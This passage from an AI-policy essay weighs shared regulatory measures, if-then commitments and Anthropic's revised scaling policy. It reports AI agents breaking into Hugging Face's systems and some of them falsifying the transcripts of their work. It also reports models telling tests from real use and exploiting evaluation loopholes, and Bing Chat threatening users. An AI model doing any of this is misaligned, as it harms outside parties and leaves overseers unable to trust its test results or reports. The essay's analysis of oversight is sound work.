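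The historical examples are mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, but the final version covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, but courts and officials later undid the restrictions. However, the surveillance powers that followed terrorists' use of dynamite grew and remained. The bomb-making and encryption cases were attempts to stop information from spreading, so they are a reason for caution about refusing releases but have little bearing on rules that make companies disclose more.

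Several supporters of strong measures have answered the demand for limits. Kokotajlo's group describes a capability ceiling and a pause in the mid-2030s, and Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before a suspension. The FRONTIER Act has the most direct limit. Its emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could go to court to block any other restriction on that ground. But the June order against Anthropic cited national security, not imminent catastrophe, so a later administration could issue a similar order and argue that the limit did not apply.

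## Whether the shared measures only postpone the disagreement

Congress could pass every measure that both camps support and still have to decide whether the government may keep a model off the market. A critic on either side could therefore say that the shared measures only put the argument off. That would matter if putting it off did harm, and the case that it does depends on three claims:

- The camps disagree about things that disclosure, incident reports and tests will not settle.
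- Some decisions cannot wait for more information, or nobody can undo them afterwards.
- Easy agreements use up the time and goodwill that legislators need for hard decisions.

### Whether evidence can settle the dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the best support for the claim about evidence. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that even a friendlier debate would leave differences in worldview that are "unlikely to be empirically resolved". They describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and sees their lack of a concrete scenario as a flaw. Narayanan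 and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", because the parts of their view depend on each other.

Tests may also become less informative as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Someone who sees AI as an autonomous agent would expect this behavior from a system that hides its goals, and would not find a clean test result reassuring.

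But the claim goes too far. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the same newsletter that a reader can consistently accept their arguments about the economy without their arguments about safety, or the reverse. Their main safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Hugging Face breach counts against that argument, while several years in which developers contained much stronger agents would count in its favour. An incident registry that recorded how often agents escaped, and how quickly their developers noticed, would therefore help to settle the part of the dispute that matters most for safety law.

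Legislators can also act without a settled worldview. Two people who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible can agree that a company should isolate agents that have just attacked a stranger's computers. The shared measures can supply the facts for such decisions even if the larger question stays open for decades.

### Decisions that cannot wait

The clearest example is the publication of model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. While governments gather information, developers decide what to publish, so waiting preserves the openness that Narayanan and Kapoor favour and Kokotajlo fears. Kokotajlo could fairly object that each release settles part of the disagreement against his side.

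The product camp also has reason to fear an irreversible decision, since a licensing system would be hard to dismantle. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which Congress tried to regulate home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. A licensing office designed for the models of 2027 could become obsolete just as quickly and still exist in 2040.

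Overriding state law is also hard to reverse. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so Winter and Bullock expect a broad override to stay in force and few federal rules to follow it. They say that Congress has always decided how to regulate a new technology before displacing state laws on it. They advise replacing state rules one subject at a time, with a federal rule on the same subject in the same bill. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this pattern for disclosure, audits and incident reports.

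Winter and Bullock also warn that institutions respond badly to exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by about 25 per cent a year. Officials who wait for unmistakable signs of danger from AI could be similarly late. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that effects lag behind capabilities. This holds for hospitals and law firms, which have to adopt a system before it can harm them, but Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that attacked it.

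Only a few decisions cannot wait. A government can put off licensing and return to it later with better information, but if it puts off deciding whether a particular dangerous model may be made public, the developer may publish the model first. The objection that the shared measures only postpone the disagreement is strongest in cases like this.

### Whether easy agreements crowd out hard ones

Narayanan and Kapoor see the easy measures as a test of what governments can do. Even policies that both sides accept will be "a huge challenge in practice", they write in the newsletter, and if these fail there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want. The federal whistleblower bill has stalled despite sponsors in both parties, which supports their view.

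California's experience is also evidence against crowding out, because the governor's office still recommended a shutdown power just over a year after SB 53. But this is only one state, and the summer's attacks probably explain the recommendation more than SB 53 does.

An easy bill takes attention from a hard one only if the hard one could have passed. A treaty against frontier development seems unlikely to pass, as Winter and Bullock argued, and so does the moratorium on building data centres, which they also ruled out. A power to suspend a model in an emergency is more plausible, and it had sponsors from both parties by July. A campaigner who wants that power now has some reason to worry that Congress will pass the reporting rules, announce that it has dealt with AI, and move on.

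### The case for optionality

Winter and Bullock's reply to the postponement argument is that governments should postpone heavy regulation deliberately and use the time to become capable of regulating well. They call this strategy "radical optionality". It is radical because of how much they would spend on it, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
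2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to reduce their risks and share their benefits.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

They leave others to defend the first assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject its timescale, but they could accept weaker versions of the other assumptions. They also want more technical expertise in government, and they advise policymakers to be ready to change course. The strategy therefore does not depend on settling when transformative AI will arrive.

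The first and fourth assumptions are in tension, however. If transformative AI arrives in three years and a competent agency takes five to build, the agency will be too late. Winter and Bullock answer that even a half-prepared government does better than an unprepared one. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who predicted that the US government would take over the development of advanced AI in a crash programme, starting in perhaps 2027 or 2028. They compare this to studying all night before an exam, and argue that the programme would go better if officials already had information and staff. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid such a centralised programme by developing technologies that favour defence. They argue that he should support preparation too, because a government with other good options has less reason to seize control.

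Their appeal to people who already want much stricter rules rests on similar reasoning. People can support preparation without sharing Winter and Bullock's view that a treaty or a moratorium would be bad policy, and an agency that already has technical staff could enforce strict rules sooner. Campaigners have reason to accept this argument if preparation makes strict rules more likely, or at least no less likely, and California's experience suggests that it can.

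The campaigner could still raise a stronger objection, that governments lose the option to control a model once its weights spread. Winter and Bullock accept this for theft, and want strong security at AI companies because a government cannot control how people use a model that a foreign power already has. The same reasoning applies when a developer publishes its strongest model, yet their list of measures includes no limit on publication. If they applied optionality consistently, they would favour delaying the release of the most dangerous weights, and supporters of the product framing would no longer agree.

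Their programme also builds governments' knowledge faster than their power to act. They want regulators to have flexible powers, but they deliberately left out any large expansion of emergency powers because governments can abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which, they say, the government appeared to be punishing a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might need the powers involved if there were a real emergency.

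### What information is worth

Information has practical value when it could change a decision. We can calculate that value from the invented payoff table in the discussion of no-regret policies. In that table, transparency scores +2 if AI is a product and +3 if it is an agent, licensing scores −6 and +10, and open release scores +5 and −20.

A legislator who thinks the two framings are equally likely would value transparency at 2.5 on average, licensing at 2 and open release at −7.5, so she would choose transparency.

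Now suppose she can wait for a signal, such as a set of test results, that is right 80 per cent of the time whichever framing is true. Half the time it will point to the agent framing. She will then consider that framing 80 per cent likely, so she will choose licensing, worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, over transparency, worth 2.8. The other half of the time it will point to the product framing. Transparency will then be worth 2.2 and open release 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, so she will keep transparency. Her average result is (6.8 + 2.2) / 2 = 4.5. With a perfect signal she would always choose correctly between licensing and open release, for an average of (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5.

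| What the legislator has | Expected value | Gain from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 2.5 | – |
| A signal that is right 80% of the time, used at once | 4.5 | 2 |
| The same signal, used halfway through the period | 3.5 | 1 |
| The same signal, with no power to act on it | 2.5 | 0 |
| A perfect signal, used at once | 7.5 | 5 |

The third row assumes that a policy's effects build up evenly over time. If the worst harm comes early, a late signal may be useless. The fourth row illustrates the postponement argument numerically, because a legislator who is not allowed to change policy gains nothing from learning more. With the 80 per cent signal, the whole gain comes from being able to adopt licensing if the evidence supports it. A law that required disclosure but ruled out any later restriction would eliminate that gain.

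The same signal affects people differently depending on what they already believed. Suppose one voter at first gives the agent framing a probability of 20 per cent and another gives it 90 per cent. If a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time points to the agent framing, the first voter moves to 50 per cent. Licensing becomes the best choice at about 53 per cent, so he still opposes it and she still supports it. If the signal were right 90 per cent of the time, he would move to 69 per cent, and both would choose licensing. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate test does more to end the disagreement than additional weak tests.

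Both voters would have to agree on how accurate the signal is, and the real camps often don't. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations that use this kind of probability. But the conclusion that information is useful only if someone has the power to act on it does not depend on the numbers.

### When a call for evidence becomes a way to delay

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

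The dilemma gives a company that dislikes regulation an easy argument, since it can always ask for one more study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how industries used this argument over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The paper prints his words beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and has readers guess which is which.

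They say that the people who call for evidence-based AI policy are a diverse group that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, and similar wording does not prove similar motives. But they also found that five of the seventeen researchers behind a prominent 2024 article calling for such policy had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. They add that a good record can mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights helped engineers discount warnings before it exploded on its tenth launch.

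Casper and colleagues resolve part of the dilemma by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues propose fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In February 2025 the United States had only one of the fifteen fully in place, a government institute for AI.

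Without such rules, some of the evidence will never exist. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because opponents could use the document in court. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

Casper and colleagues make a strong case against delaying the shared measures themselves. They say less about the delay that could follow once a government has the reports and an industry asks it to wait for better ones. They expect stronger rules if the evidence persuades policymakers, but a policymaker can remain unpersuaded for years. One way to test whether a call for more evidence is sincere is to ask what finding would change the speaker's vote, and then write that finding into the law as a trigger for stronger rules.

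### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a rule fixed in advance that takes effect only when a stated trigger is met. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules as a more flexible alternative to ordinary regulation. They also suit a divided legislature. Members who think AI will stay under control give up little by voting for such a rule, because they expect the trigger never to be met, while members who expect AI systems to escape control gain a lot, because they think the rule will probably apply. Both groups have to agree on what the rule requires before they know which company it will affect.

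A workable commitment has to say what the trigger is, who decides whether it has been met, who may then act, and by when. Here is a draft:

- Trigger: an AI system breaks into computers that belong to someone other than its developer, without the permission of either.
- Measurer: the government's testing centre. The developer must hand over its logs within 72 hours of discovering the break-in, and the centre must decide within ten days whether the trigger has been met.
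- Authority: if it has, the commerce secretary must order the developer to stop running that model, and any more capable one, as an agent with access to outside networks.
- Deadline: the order takes effect the day after the finding. It lapses after 45 days unless a federal judge extends it.

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Under this rule, the testing centre would have had the logs by 23 July and made its finding by 2 August. The order would have taken effect on 3 August and lapsed on 17 September. A report to California would have been due under SB 53 on 4 August, a day after the order took effect.

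The draft is mild by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for extraordinary interventions, because the harm has already happened, the burden falls on the company that caused it, and the power comes from an ordinary statute. Supporters of the agent framing would like that it covers models the company has never released, but the product camp would probably object that it also covers released ones. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol when the model took part in the attack, so paying customers would have lost the use of it as an agent for more than six weeks. A fair amendment would let the company restore access earlier if it showed the centre that it had fixed the fault.

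The more serious defect is that this trigger is met only after a break-in. The rule would be useless if the first escape were the catastrophe. It would also do nothing about copies of a model whose weights were already public. An earlier trigger would have to be a capability, such as the ability to speed up AI research by a stated amount, and capabilities are much harder to judge than break-ins. Anthropic has tried capability triggers for longer than any government.

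### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The plan required the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

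The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and the promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risks are contained, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

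In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. It also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But it had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, and this mostly did not happen.

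One reason was that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The evidence dilemma arose even though the company had full access to its own models and strongly wanted to know the answer.

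Anthropic also cited slow government action and the disadvantages of acting alone. It quoted a RAND report's finding that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic is judging its own conduct, and it benefits from the more permissive rule. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which is a weaker assurance than a promise to pause.

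This case gives some support to critics who say that agreement only postpones the dispute. The commitment was easy to make in 2023, when the higher thresholds were far away, and Anthropic rewrote it before reaching them. The original commitment also lacked most of the parts of a working if-then rule. Anthropic set the triggers, measured its own models, decided what to do and could amend the policy with its board's approval. Now the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky.

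A law could fix several of these weaknesses. It would bind competitors too, so a developer could no longer object to acting alone. It would also be hard to rewrite as its trigger approached, because the difficulty of passing bills that holds back new AI laws would also hold back amendments. California's SB 53 does not go that far, because it lets a developer rewrite the framework that binds it.

No law would have made the biology tests clearer, though. Anthropic's new threshold for AI research has the same problem. The company will treat a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one. Some of METR's estimates of the company's speed-up were below that doubling and others were above it, and they used a later baseline. An official deciding whether the threshold had been crossed could have defended either answer.

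An if-then rule therefore has to say what happens when the measurer cannot tell whether its condition has been met, and the two camps disagree again about this. Someone who fears an autonomous system wants the safeguards to apply until the developer shows that they are unnecessary, while someone who sees a product wants no restriction until the government proves that it is needed. Anthropic applied the safeguards in doubtful cases, at what it called reasonable cost. That suggests a partial answer, which is to apply the cheap safeguards in cases of doubt and keep the expensive ones for clear findings.

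The draft rule would need a clause of this kind as well. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified the transcripts of their work, so the testing centre might still not know by the tenth day what a model had done. The clause could keep the agents off outside networks for another ten days while the centre investigated, and then end the restriction unless the centre had made a finding. Without such a clause, the head of the testing centre would have to choose between the two camps' answers within days of an attack.
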